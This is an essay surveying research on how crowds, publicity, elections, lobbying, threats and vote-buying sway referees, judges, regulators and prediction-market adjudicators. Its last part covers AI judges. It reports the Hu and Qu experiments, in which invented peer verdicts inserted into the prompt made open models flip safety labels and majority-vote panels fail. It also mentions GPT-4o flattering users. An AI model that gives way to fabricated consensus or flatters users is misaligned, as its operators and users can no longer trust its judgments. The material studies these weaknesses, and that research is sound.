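If crowds sway referees, they should sway some decisions more than others. Cohen and her colleagues Florian Auferoth and Zvika Neeman compared two kinds of decision in Germany's top two football divisions. A television replay usually shows within seconds whether a goal should stand or a foul deserves a penalty kick, but reasonable people often disagree about whether a foul deserves a yellow card.

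Their explanation can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose that appeasing the crowd is worth P to a referee, that outsiders can prove a wrong call with probability q, and that exposure costs the referee L. Favouring the home team then pays only if

P > qL

For a goal that should not have stood, q is close to 1. For a doubtful yellow card it is close to 0, so even a small wish to quieten the crowd can change the decision. L is substantial, because an official observer rates the referee at every match and the German football association dismisses referees it finds biased. A first-division referee earned €3,800 a match on top of a basic salary of about €70,000. Referees need not calculate any of this, and Cohen and her colleagues think the bias may be subconscious, since a debatable call is easy to justify to oneself as well as to others.

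The researchers took their data on mistakes over goals and penalties from a website where a panel of fans of different clubs votes on disputed calls the day after each match. The panel records only mistakes that directly affected the score. The researchers compared the period before video review, the period with video review and full crowds, and the period from March 2020 to the middle of the next season, which had video review and few or no spectators.

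| Average per match | No video review, crowd | Video review, crowd | Video review, little or no crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes against home team | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mistakes against visitors | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Yellow cards, home team | 1.77 | 1.73 | 2.17 |
| Yellow cards, visitors | 2.15 | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| Matches | 4,274 | 1,062 | 395 |

Mistakes affected home and away teams about equally in all three periods, even in important games. Such mistakes occurred only about once every three matches before video review, so a small bias could have gone undetected, but there was nothing like the gap in yellow cards. Home teams received nearly a fifth fewer yellow cards than visitors when a crowd was present, and that gap almost closed when there was no crowd.

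The gap in cards between visitors and home teams closed because home teams' cards rose by a quarter when the crowds left, while visitors' cards rose only slightly. Reade and colleagues instead found that visitors' cards fell and home teams' stayed about the same. The pandemic may have changed how strictly referees punished everyone, which would affect both totals but largely cancel out in the gap between them. Both studies therefore indicate that crowds favour the home team, but they differ on whether referees spare the hosts or punish the visitors.

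### Making up for a mistake

Cohen and her colleagues also expected pressure to work better when the referee thinks the crowd's complaint is valid. They compared yellow cards before and after the referee's first mistake in a match with yellow cards in the first and second halves of matches without mistakes, scaling the counts to 45 minutes. Before video review, a mistake against the home team was followed by a shift of about 0.3 cards in its favour. There was no similar shift towards the visitors after a mistake against them. The shift towards the home team was clear in important games and in games that were level when the mistake happened, and absent in the others.

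The asymmetry suggests that referees were responding to the crowd and not just to a guilty conscience, but the figure of 0.3 probably overstates the response. According to the study's coefficients, visitors had received only 0.02 more cards than the home team before the mistake, an unusually small gap, and received 0.36 more after it. The usual difference in the second half of a match without mistakes is 0.20, so about half of the shift is a return to the normal gap, which could have happened anyway.

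Tactics could also explain the shift. A home team that has fallen behind may attack more, and the visitors may commit more fouls to stop it. Cohen and her colleagues think this is less likely because the shift disappeared in matches with little or no crowd. That comparison is weak evidence, since only 64 of those matches contained a mistake.

Referees compensated for a wrong goal through decisions that were harder to prove wrong. They do not seem to have compensated with another wrong goal. When a match had a second mistake after one against the home team, the second went against the visitors 54% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance.

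### Video review and its blind spot

Video review, in which officials watch replays and advise the referee, reduced mistakes about goals and penalties from 0.37 to 0.22 a match. It barely changed the gap in yellow cards, because the rules did not let video officials check them.

Video review may have made referees more inclined to compensate teams for their mistakes, because a mistake that a replay could have prevented is more embarrassing. Leaving out mistakes in the last five minutes, the shift in cards after mistakes against the home team rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 under video review. With those mistakes included, the shift was 0.34 and could have been due to chance. There was also weak evidence that referees compensated visiting teams under video review, which fits embarrassment better than fear of the crowd.

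An extra official can also change how the first one behaves. Cohen and her colleagues cite research on European rugby, where adding an off-field referee did not reduce home advantage. Those researchers suggested that referees on the pitch had been guarding against favouring the home team, and relaxed once they had help.

Older Bundesliga research poses a problem for the idea that visibility protects a decision. Thomas Dohmen, using matches from 1993 to 2004, and Matthias Sutter and Martin Kocher, using the 2000–01 season, found that referees favoured home teams over goals and penalties, even though television replays existed then too. Cohen and her colleagues suggest that later referees were more professional and worked under closer media scrutiny. Differences in measurement may also matter, since the older studies relied on expert judgments and journalists' reports instead of a fans' panel.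 A real change would fit the inequality only if referees had become more likely to be caught or to face worse consequences when caught, because a replay does little to restrain a referee who expects no consequences.

### The evening news and French sentences

Jurors watch television, though they rarely face a shouting crowd. In *The impact of the media on court decisions*, Ouss and Philippe (2016) compared French court sentences with the previous night's stories on the two main evening news programmes. Which stories air the night before a verdict is largely a matter of chance, so the defendants should be similar regardless of what was on the news.

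In the assize courts, which try serious crimes, each crime story added an average of 24 days to sentences passed the next day, and each story about a miscarriage of justice took off 37 days. The stories concerned other people's cases. Only the previous evening's news had an effect, and the effect was larger when more people were watching. Reports on unemployment or natural disasters made no difference, so a bad mood alone does not explain the effect. The journal article, *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection* (2018), makes a broader comparison and finds that sentences were three months longer when the verdict followed coverage of crime.

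News stories did not change the chance of an acquittal. Sentence length, like a yellow card, leaves room for judgment, and nobody can show that a particular sentence is 24 days too long. The parallel is partial, because a wrong verdict is also hard to detect when it is given.

Ouss and Philippe found the effect in courts where jurors sit beside professional judges, but not in courts made up entirely of professionals. They concluded that experience probably protects against irrelevant news. That is plausible, but the two kinds of court also hear different cases. Adding 24 days to a ten-year sentence lengthens it by 0.7%. The same percentage of a six-month sentence is about one day, which would be much harder to detect. Judges and jurors on a mixed bench also decide together, so the comparison can't be used to work out how much each person changed their mind.

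France has since moved some serious trials away from juries. Jacobin's *The Pelicot Trial Exposes France’s Jury Problem* (2025) describes how, after a 2023 reform, five professional judges heard the largest rape trial in modern French history. If experience does protect judges, news coverage should influence the new courts less than it influences juries. The magazine objects that these courts exclude the wider public, whom Gisèle Pelicot, the victim, had wanted in the debate.

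### Publicity about the case itself

Unlike the French stories, which were about strangers, a campaign usually concerns the defendant. Psychologists have studied such publicity for decades, mainly by showing news reports to volunteers who then act as jurors. The standard reference is still a 1999 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies. The Jury Expert (2014) summarizes this research as showing that jurors who have seen negative publicity are more likely to find the defendant guilty than those who have seen less or none.

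Another meta-analysis, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, combined 98 measured effects and found that hostile coverage made the defendant seem guiltier and sympathetic coverage made the defendant seem less guilty. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, on whether the case was real and on whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries.

Deliberation can change how media coverage affects verdicts. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* describes an experiment by Christine Ruva and Angela Coy with 96 mock juries. After deliberation, the verdicts of jurors who had read articles against the defendant did not differ significantly from those of jurors who had read none. Articles that weakened the prosecution's case had a more lasting effect. Juries whose members had all read them acquitted every time, according to the University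 of South Florida, and on mixed juries the bias spread to members who had not read them. A campaign might therefore influence a jury without reaching every juror.

Jon Bruschke, a communications scholar, thinks researchers have massively overstated the effect of publicity. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he objects that laboratory studies leave too little time between the news and the verdict. He also points out that federal murder trials had the same conviction rate whether they received heavy publicity or none. The objection about timing is strong, particularly since the French effect faded so quickly. The comparison of conviction rates is weaker, because famous cases may attract better lawyers and more careful jury selection, which could hide an effect. The laboratory evidence shows that publicity can bias jurors, but it is a poor guide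 to how often it changes real verdicts.

Professional training may not fully protect judges either. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024), a review of the psychology, reports that many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read, and many judges believe they can correct for a juror's exposure, but that both are typically wrong.

### From a stadium to an online campaign

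Content moderators, like referees, make quick decisions, often on matters of judgment, and may face angry people who want one particular answer. Moderators' mistakes are usually even harder for outsiders to prove, because millions of people can watch a replay of a foul but few can examine a post after a platform has removed it. This makes q small in the inequality, so it would take less pressure to sway the decision.

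However, P may also be small. Moderators see a number beside a post rather than hear 30,000 people shouting, and the senders rarely know which moderator will read their complaints. A hostile campaign can reach a named judge or regulator at home and go on for months, whereas a referee can leave the stadium. Judges who face re-election are even more exposed because the public can remove them. The football results therefore give a reason to expect pressure to work online, but they cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect.

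The strongest studies compare a crowd with no crowd, so they provide little evidence on whether 2,000 complaints would have more effect than 200. Research on crowd size is inconsistent. Some of the studies that Arrondel and colleagues review found that home advantage grew with attendance, and others found no difference. If the presence of a hostile group matters more than its size, a small campaign could do most of the damage that a large one would, and removing half of a campaign's messages would achieve little.

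Referees also know that the home fans are partisan, so they can learn little from the noise about whether a tackle was a foul. An astroturf campaign hides its partisanship, so an adjudicator may mistake its messages for independent evidence. Online campaigns can therefore mislead as well as intimidate, while the stadium studies mostly measure something closer to intimidation.

Cohen's results on compensation suggest a tactic that needs no deception. An organizer could publicize a real mistake against the group, then press for a favourable decision in an unrelated borderline case. A moderator who felt the first complaint was fair might find the second harder to refuse. This is only a hypothesis for platforms, but researchers could test it by giving moderators the same borderline posts with and without a reminder of an earlier mistake.

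Tribunals have more time than referees. They can hear both sides, write reasons and wait for tempers to cool, and an appeal court may check their work. If news affects them as briefly as it affected the French courts, only publicity just before the decision would matter. Organizers who know the date can time their campaign to match, though secret votes would make it harder to target particular members.

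The crowd also changed how the players played, and a campaign can similarly change a case before anyone judges it. A frightened witness may withdraw, or someone may delete a disputed post to end the abuse. Even an adjudicator who resists all pressure would then have less evidence to work with.

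## Lobbying, elections, threats and bought votes

Trial judges in 39 American states stand for re-election, according to *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004), so they have reason to worry about how voters will see their rulings.

### Sentences as an election nears

Huber and Gordon studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that judges gave longer sentences as their next vote approached. For similar crimes, a judge about to face the voters gave about three months more than one who had just won, when the median sentence was about a year. This happened even though Pennsylvania's system should put little of this pressure on judges. Once elected, they serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent.

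Electoral pressure on judges added an estimated 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time in the cases studied. The estimate assumes that judges feel no such pressure on the first day of a term, so the true total could be higher.

In Huber and Gordon's explanation, voters know so little about trial judges that one publicized case can decide the vote, and publicity nearly always concerns sentences that look too short. If a released prisoner commits another crime, police unions, victims' groups and reporters have reason to name the judge. A prisoner who got ten years instead of seven attracts much less attention, since almost every prisoner says the sentence was too long. So a judge who wants to stay out of the news has reason to err toward longer sentences. Few judges lose their seats, but that doesn't prove they are independent, because judges who never give anyone cause to campaign against them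 would also keep winning.

*Judicial Decision Making* (Cohen, Klement and Neeman, 2015) reaches a different conclusion about Pennsylvania. It argues that judges act against their own reputations before an election, so strict judges become more lenient and lenient ones become stricter. Huber and Gordon estimated that even the most punitive judge in their data became harsher, but they predicted how punitive a judge was from age, sex and experience as a prosecutor. Cohen, Klement and Neeman used the judge's past sentences, which are closer to what a voter or reporter would notice. In both studies the sentence depended partly on the date of the election, and both results could be right if the lenient judges changed more than the strict ones.

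Washington State provides stronger evidence that elections are the cause. Judges there stand for election every four years, and opponents can run against them. *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) examined 18,447 sentences for murder, rape, robbery and assault between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, or roughly six months on the average sentence of 67 months.

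Challengers had to register by the end of July, and a judge with no opponent by then was safe. Sentence lengths changed abruptly when a judge's own electoral cycle ended, but not when other officials' cycles did. The pattern did not appear among retiring judges or in sentences for less serious crimes. Sentences in neighbouring Oregon, which elects its judges on a different timetable, did not follow Washington's electoral cycle. It is hard to think of a cause other than elections that would fit all these results.

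Much of the increase came from sentences above the state's guideline range. Judges imposed these in only about 6% of the serious cases, but they became 50% more common over the cycle. As with yellow cards in football, pressure affected decisions where the rules left room for judgment.

Elections do not have this effect everywhere. In The Emancipator (2023), the retired California judge LaDoris Cordell cites a review of ten analyses, all of which found harsher sentencing before elections. But Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, applied one method to ten states and found clear cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, where other researchers had already reported them.

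| State | Result |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Washington, North Carolina | Longer sentences before elections |
| Georgia, Kentucky, Minnesota | No cycle, with precise estimates |
| Alabama, Colorado, Tennessee | Inconclusive |
| Virginia (judges appointed) | No significant cycle |

Dippel and Poyker think competition best explains the differences between states. Challengers ran in 38% of judicial elections in North Carolina and 32% in Washington, but in only 13% in Georgia and 10% in Minnesota. Kentucky fits this explanation less well, because 33% of its elections had a challenger. Its races averaged only six donors, against 30 in Washington, so perhaps a challenger without money is not much of a threat. But with only ten states, many other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

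Researchers also disagree about who receives the extra punishment. Mother Jones' *3 Problems With Recalling the Judge You Hate* (2017) reports a study of Kansas districts with partisan judicial elections, where incarceration rates rose in election years for Black defendants but not white ones. Dippel and Poyker, whose data do not include Kansas, found no statistically significant difference between the cycles for white and minority defendants.

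### The recall of Judge Persky

In some states, voters can also remove a judge in the middle of a term. In 2016 Judge Aaron Persky of Santa Clara County, California, sentenced the Stanford swimmer Brock Turner to six months in jail for sexually assaulting an unconscious woman. The maximum was 14 years. More than 1.3 million people supported an online petition against Persky, according to Fortune (2018). The Stanford law professor Michele Dauber led a campaign to recall him, and voters removed him in 2018.

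Cordell, who opposed the recall, points out that Persky had followed the probation department's recommendation and that the sentence was lawful. The state body that investigates judges reviewed his rulings and found no evidence of bias.

In *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections* (2022), the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso report that sentences from other judges in six California counties suddenly became more severe when the campaign was announced. Sentences became roughly 30% longer on average, according to The New Yorker's *Revisiting the Brock Turner Case* (2023), which describes data on nearly 20,000 sentences by more than 150 judges. Further tests suggested that judges, not prosecutors, had changed their behaviour.

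The increase came mainly from nonsexual crimes. It also left existing racial disparities in place, so Black and Hispanic defendants served a disproportionate share of the extra time. Dauber had objected to leniency towards Turner, a privileged white defendant, but most of the people who received longer sentences because of the campaign had little in common with him.

Cordell puts the total at 88 to 403 extra years of incarceration over 45 days in the six counties. The range is so wide that the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The statewide estimate of 773 to 2,442 years is even less certain, because it assumes that judges elsewhere in California reacted similarly.

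An earlier version, *A Silent Corrupting Force?*, found no similar jump when Persky lost his seat. Judges may have revised their view of the risk when the campaign began and learned little more from the vote. But Dauber started the campaign soon after the victim's statement had spread worldwide, so the timing alone cannot show whether judges feared for their jobs, reacted to the publicity, or sincerely changed their minds about what crimes deserve.

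### What elections are for

Dauber told Mother Jones that judges "are serving at the pleasure of the people". This argument is worth taking seriously because the law gives judges wide discretion over sentences, and without some influence from voters they will use it according to their own views. Berdejó and Yuchtman cite surveys from 1972 to 2006 in which 82.8% of Americans thought their local courts were not harsh enough. On this view, elections are working when they lead to longer sentences, and judges are at fault for being too lenient between elections.

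The surveys may partly reflect how people hear about crime. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment by Julian Roberts and a colleague in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. Voters who know a case only from the news are therefore reacting to different evidence from the judge.

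Accountability also cannot justify giving longer sentences only when an election is near. If the public wants longer sentences for robbery, it presumably wants them throughout a judge's term, and a robbery is no worse because the judge faces re-election soon.

California's lawmakers avoided this problem when they responded to the Turner case. They passed a bill that required minimum sentences in sexual assault cases and closed a loophole for cases involving intoxication. People can dispute whether minimum sentences are wise, but a statute applies to every later defendant and doesn't depend on how frightened a judge is. Persky himself complained, CBS News reported, that recalls would push judges to follow public opinion instead of the law. Cordell would keep recalls for corruption and other misconduct, but amend state constitutions so that voters could not remove a judge for a lawful use of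 discretion.

### Private meetings about public rules

Career officials at federal agencies do not run for office, but the White House can delay their work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews most of the important rules before agencies publish them. It cannot formally order changes, but it can delay a rule indefinitely, so agencies usually do what it suggests. A company that has failed to persuade an agency can therefore lobby OMB. Officials there meet any group that asks, and since 1993 they have had to log the meetings publicly.

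Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, used plagiarism-detection software to compare the final rules agencies sent to OMB with the published versions. Agencies had already dealt with public comments before sending the rules, so the comparison mostly leaves out changes made in response to them. Of 1,526 rules reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, groups lobbied OMB on 126. The text of the lobbied rules changed by 18% on average, with a median of 11%.

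Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change. Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more.

In one of Haeder and Yackee's examples, the lobbyists were adjudicators. The Social Security Administration wanted to set a minimum number of cases its judges had to process each year and to take over scheduling their hearings. The judges' union met with OMB officials, and the rule published afterwards had no minimum and made the scheduling plan a three-year pilot. Haeder and Yackee treat the sequence as suggestive because they cannot show that the meeting caused the changes.

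They found no statistically significant effect for meetings attended only by public interest groups. Their estimate for those meetings was larger, at 5.0 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 11.4. The data therefore do not show that OMB listened less to public interest groups in a given meeting. Industry had a clearer advantage in attendance. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* found that 65% of participants came from regulated industries and 12% from public interest groups. The center is itself an advocacy group, but these figures are counts of who attended.

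We also cannot tell from the amount of changed text who benefited, because a rule could change a great deal in a direction the lobbyists disliked. Haeder and Yackee checked by hand how important the changes were and got similar results, but left open whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker.

Selection is the harder problem, because groups are more likely to ask for a meeting when they expect OMB to be receptive, and a badly drafted rule may attract both lobbyists and corrections. Haeder and Yackee used a two-stage model that first predicts which rules attract lobbying, but they describe their result as an association that may not be causal.

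Cass Sunstein, who used to run the review office, says that the meetings do not influence its decisions. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* replies that lobbyists must find the meetings valuable because they hold so many. That is weak evidence of influence, because lobbyists may also want meetings to show clients that they are doing something. The Regulatory Review's *OIRA and the Public*, a speech defending the office, makes the better argument that the review relies mainly on written comments and the views of other agencies. A meeting that only repeats what is already in writing adds little information, though it may still show officials how strongly a group will fight.

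Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, measured the value of lobbying by tracking share prices in the hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Meetings and comments were both associated with unusual gains, worth tens of billions of dollars in total, but the gains associated with meetings were larger. Selection could also affect this result, if the firms that sought meetings were those with the most to gain.

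This research suggests that private access achieves more than mass public campaigns. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found no association between mass campaigns and better results for the coalitions that ran them. But none of these studies compares the same request made privately and through a mass campaign. Companies hold most of the meetings and public interest groups run most of the campaigns, and the two usually want different things from a rule.

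A meeting is not necessarily pressure, either. A company may bring data on costs that the agency lacks and should want. The meeting is unfair to opponents if they do not know what the company said and so cannot answer it. They can learn from a log that the meeting took place, but to reply they need to know what was said.

### Threats and leaked names

Lobbying goes through a formal process, but threatening an adjudicator requires only a name and a way to reach them. The target can also be someone whose evidence decides the outcome. Prediction markets let people bet on real events, and many rely on news reports to settle bets. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground in Israel. A bet on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, depended on whether a missile had landed or Israel's air defences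 had intercepted it.

Bettors who stood to lose pressured Fabian to change his article, and some threatened to kill him. He refused and made the threats public. If he had given in, an honest adjudicator following the market's rules could have reached the wrong answer by relying on the altered article. Fabian had not agreed to judge anything, and he had none of the protection that a court can give a witness.

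Anonymity protects many academic reviewers from this kind of pressure. In late November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, a website that manages peer review, let people look up the names of anonymous reviewers. At the time, authors who had submitted papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, were replying to their reviewers, who could still revise their scores. An author could find out who had given a paper a low score and contact that person privately.

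ICLR's organizers warned that they would reject papers by anyone who exploited the leak and ban that person from the conference for several years. They also stopped the discussion, restored the pre-discussion scores and gave every paper a new area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The leak did not reveal the new chairs' assignments, so authors could not use it to find out whom to approach.

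Restoring the old scores removed any increase that a reviewer had made out of fear or in return for a favour. It also removed increases that authors had earned by answering a criticism well, because the organizers could not easily tell the two apart. The new chairs could still read the authors' replies, which limited the harm to honest authors. But the reset could not make the reviewers anonymous again, and a reviewer who expects to need a job or a reference from an angry author may be more cautious next time.

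### Rulings weighted by tokens

Polymarket sends disputed bets to a system called UMA, where owners of a digital token act as adjudicators. Someone first proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer, it stands. If the dispute continues, token holders vote, and their votes are weighted by the number of tokens each has committed. Voters in the majority earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose a small part of their holding.

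The system lets anyone who can buy tokens buy votes openly. Low turnout makes this cheaper. Suppose there are 100 million tokens, one holder has 5 million, and a simple majority of votes cast decides the outcome.

| Tokens voted | Large holder's share of the vote | Share of other votes needed to defeat the holder |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | More than 53% |
| 20 million | 25% | More than 67% |
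| 12 million | 42% | More than 86% |
| 8 million | 63% | Impossible |

When a large holder casts 5 million of 20 million votes, the other voters need more than 10 million of their 15 million to win, so more than two-thirds of those votes must go the same way. If only 8 million votes are cast, the holder's 5 million are enough to win even if everyone else votes the other way. Requiring a larger majority would make it harder for such a holder to impose an answer, but easier to block one.

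In March 2025 Polymarket had a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. UMA's voters ruled that it had, although the two countries did not sign a deal until the end of April. Trading on the question had reached about $7 million. Users accused one large holder of casting 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket accepted that the ruling went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but did not refund the losers.

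A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way. They may have misread the evidence or had money on the outcome. They may also have wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. UMA's designers intended the penalty to encourage honesty, on the theory that each voter will expect the others to choose the true answer. But voters avoid the penalty by matching the majority, even if the majority is wrong. If holders expect a very large account to vote "yes", the safest vote may also be "yes", regardless of what happened in Kyiv. The account can then influence far more votes than it owns.

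Some traders thought that the large holders had no bet on the deal and had voted only to avoid the penalty. Nobody has shown publicly which explanation is right. A court would normally disqualify a judge who had money on the result, even without proof that the money had changed the ruling, but a token system that hides its voters' bets cannot apply that rule.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Companies that make AI systems also face campaigns over how those systems behave. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they relied on its warmth for company or emotional support. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

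OpenAI was deciding what to sell, so it could properly consider how many customers were unhappy, as a judge could not. Users also knew directly how much they would miss the model, which the company had underestimated. But the number of users who objected could not establish whether the model was good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and people may become attached to a model partly because of such behavior.

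The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite new petitions, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because free users could not choose the model and others had to find it in a menu. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. The campaign delayed the removal, but OpenAI still controlled both the decision and the figures outsiders could use to judge it.

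## Social pressure and persuasion on AI judges

The users who wanted GPT-4o back were trying to change a company's decision about a model. A campaign can also target a model itself, because language models now make judgments too. They check posts and chatbot conversations for harmful content. They also grade other models' answers, and developers use the grades to compare and train those models. British civil servants use a language model to sort replies to public consultations into themes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each draft award.

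Most AI judges read a case once, give a verdict and probably never face a challenge, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta. A campaign can influence such judges only through the text they receive, such as a note that other reviewers have already condemned a post. That could change if, for example, a platform let someone whose post was removed, or an AI agent acting for them, argue with the judge on appeal.

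### Why a model might give way

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers to the same question, then making the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this training also rewards agreement. Researchers call the habit of yielding to the user sycophancy, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was an extreme case. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) reviews research in which this kind of training made models yield more under repeated pushback, while larger size and training in reasoning made them more resistant.

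The form of the input also matters, because a model receives the rules, the disputed post and anything else someone has added as one stretch of text. That text can include other people's opinions, which are sometimes good evidence. Suppose a judge thinks a post is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, then learns that six reviewers, each right 80% of the time, have independently called it harmful. Each report multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so six reports raise them to 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. A judge that believes all this should conclude that the post is almost certainly harmful.

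The odds would be only 4 to 1 if five of the reviewers had copied the sixth, and still even if someone had invented all six. The sentence in the prompt could be the same whether the reviewers worked independently, copied or were invented, so a judge has to know where it came from before giving it any weight.

People also conform to win approval, even when they have learned nothing from the others. Wang argues that a model has nothing to gain or lose, so it can be influenced only through information. But training on approval could leave a model with a habit of agreeing even without a motive, and to an observer this would look much the same as conforming to win approval.

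### Six models and six invented peers

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) is the most direct test of a claimed consensus. Hu and Qu used six fairly small models that anyone can download, none newer than early 2025: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo 2 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model judged 200 items from each of six datasets, which covered harmful requests, toxic conversations and everyday moral choices.

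A model first judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message. The main message listed six peers who each gave the wrong answer. The peers were only lines of text, with no claimed expertise. In the control message, six peers abstained. The control matters because asking a model the same question twice can change its answer even if nobody offers an opinion.

One harmless item was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models labeled it safe when judging alone and unsafe after the message. Across the datasets, the models' average false alarm rate was 36.4% when judging alone, 56.5% with silent peers and 87.5% when the peers labeled harmless items unsafe.

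The study's main measure is the 31-point difference between silent and outspoken peers. This difference includes the effect of seeing the wrong answer, because the control message contained no answer. There was also a 20-point rise with silent peers, even though they provided no information about the item, possibly because a second request suggested to the models that their first answer was wrong.

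More peers had more effect. In a test with four of the models and two datasets, a single peer raised the share of harmless items that the judges changed to "unsafe" by about 12 percentage points, and with six peers the share reached 96%. A judge should respond this way if each peer is a separate witness, but one that checked whether the peers were independent would have changed its verdicts much less often.

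The models also changed their verdicts on clear cases, whereas football crowds seem to sway referees mainly on debatable calls. Among harmless items that a model had scored 0 out of 10 for harm, 85.7% became "unsafe" after the message, compared with 65.0% of those it had scored higher. The difference between the two percentages may mean little, because models use the scale differently and the most easily swayed models may give more zeros.

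On three of the datasets, Hu and Qu looked at cases where peers contradicted the verdict a model had given after the silent message. Models switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The two figures come from different mixtures of models and items, and the models varied in how they responded. Qwen2.5-7B switched readily in both directions, while a larger model in the same family rarely changed its verdict. The asymmetry may therefore not hold for other models.

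If a platform used these models, supporters of the official accused of corruption could get the activist's post removed much more easily than the activist's friends could save it. But the experiment did not test complaint counts, and a message from apparent fellow reviewers may influence a model more than a count of user reports would.

Hu and Qu also tested a message from a single purported senior reviewer who called harmful content safe. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama 3.1 abandoned 75.8%, but Mistral and OLMo 2 abandoned none. Mistral had been among the models most easily swayed by peers, so a judge that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another.

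A plain instruction to think independently, given afterwards, restored only 44% of the verdicts that Qwen2.5-7B had changed. This was the only model with enough changed verdicts for a reliable test, and the results varied between datasets.

### Why the majority vote made it worse

Developers combine AI judges in panels because a majority can outvote one member's mistake. The reasoning goes back to the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is instead wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

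Hu and Qu's panel flagged an item when at least four of the six models voted to flag it. If every model has the same false alarm rate p and errs independently, the panel's false alarm rate is

P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

where the three terms cover four, five and six votes to flag. With p = 0.875, they come to 0.137 + 0.385 + 0.449, or about 97%.

The actual panel flagged every harmless item. The average rate of 87.5% doesn't show how the errors are spread across the models, so Hu and Qu put each model's own rate into the calculation, which gives 100%. For example, if five models flag everything and the sixth flags a quarter of the harmless items, their average is 87.5%, but the panel always has at least five votes to flag.

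| What the models saw | Average model | Panel, if all models had the average rate | Panel, predicted from each model's own rate | Panel, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item alone | 36.4% | 13% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 47% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Six peers giving the wrong answer | 87.5% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Because a three-three tie leaves an item alone, a panel like this does better than its members until their false alarm rate reaches about 65%. With silent peers their rate was 56.5%, so voting still helped, but the invented verdicts raised it well past 65%. Missed harm stayed low by comparison. The average model's rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, where voting still works, and the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

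Both predictions in the table assume independent errors, but this assumption failed when the models judged alone, because the same items confused several of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By Kish's formula, ten such judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies.

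The panel failed under the wrong-answer message because the message made almost every vote worse. Shared errors weaken panels in ordinary use, but they don't explain this failure, since the observed rate matched the prediction for independent errors. Picking models from different families gives little protection if the same text sways most of them, and the 20 possible three-member panels had an average false alarm rate of at least 99.6%.

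### Whether newer models follow a claimed majority

Hu and Qu repeated the test on a small scale with four OpenAI models, using about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every verdict it could to "unsafe". Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o mini changed 78% to 95% of them. GPT-4.1 mini was the most resistant, changing 8% to 20%, while the newest model, GPT-5.4 mini, changed 12% to 58%.

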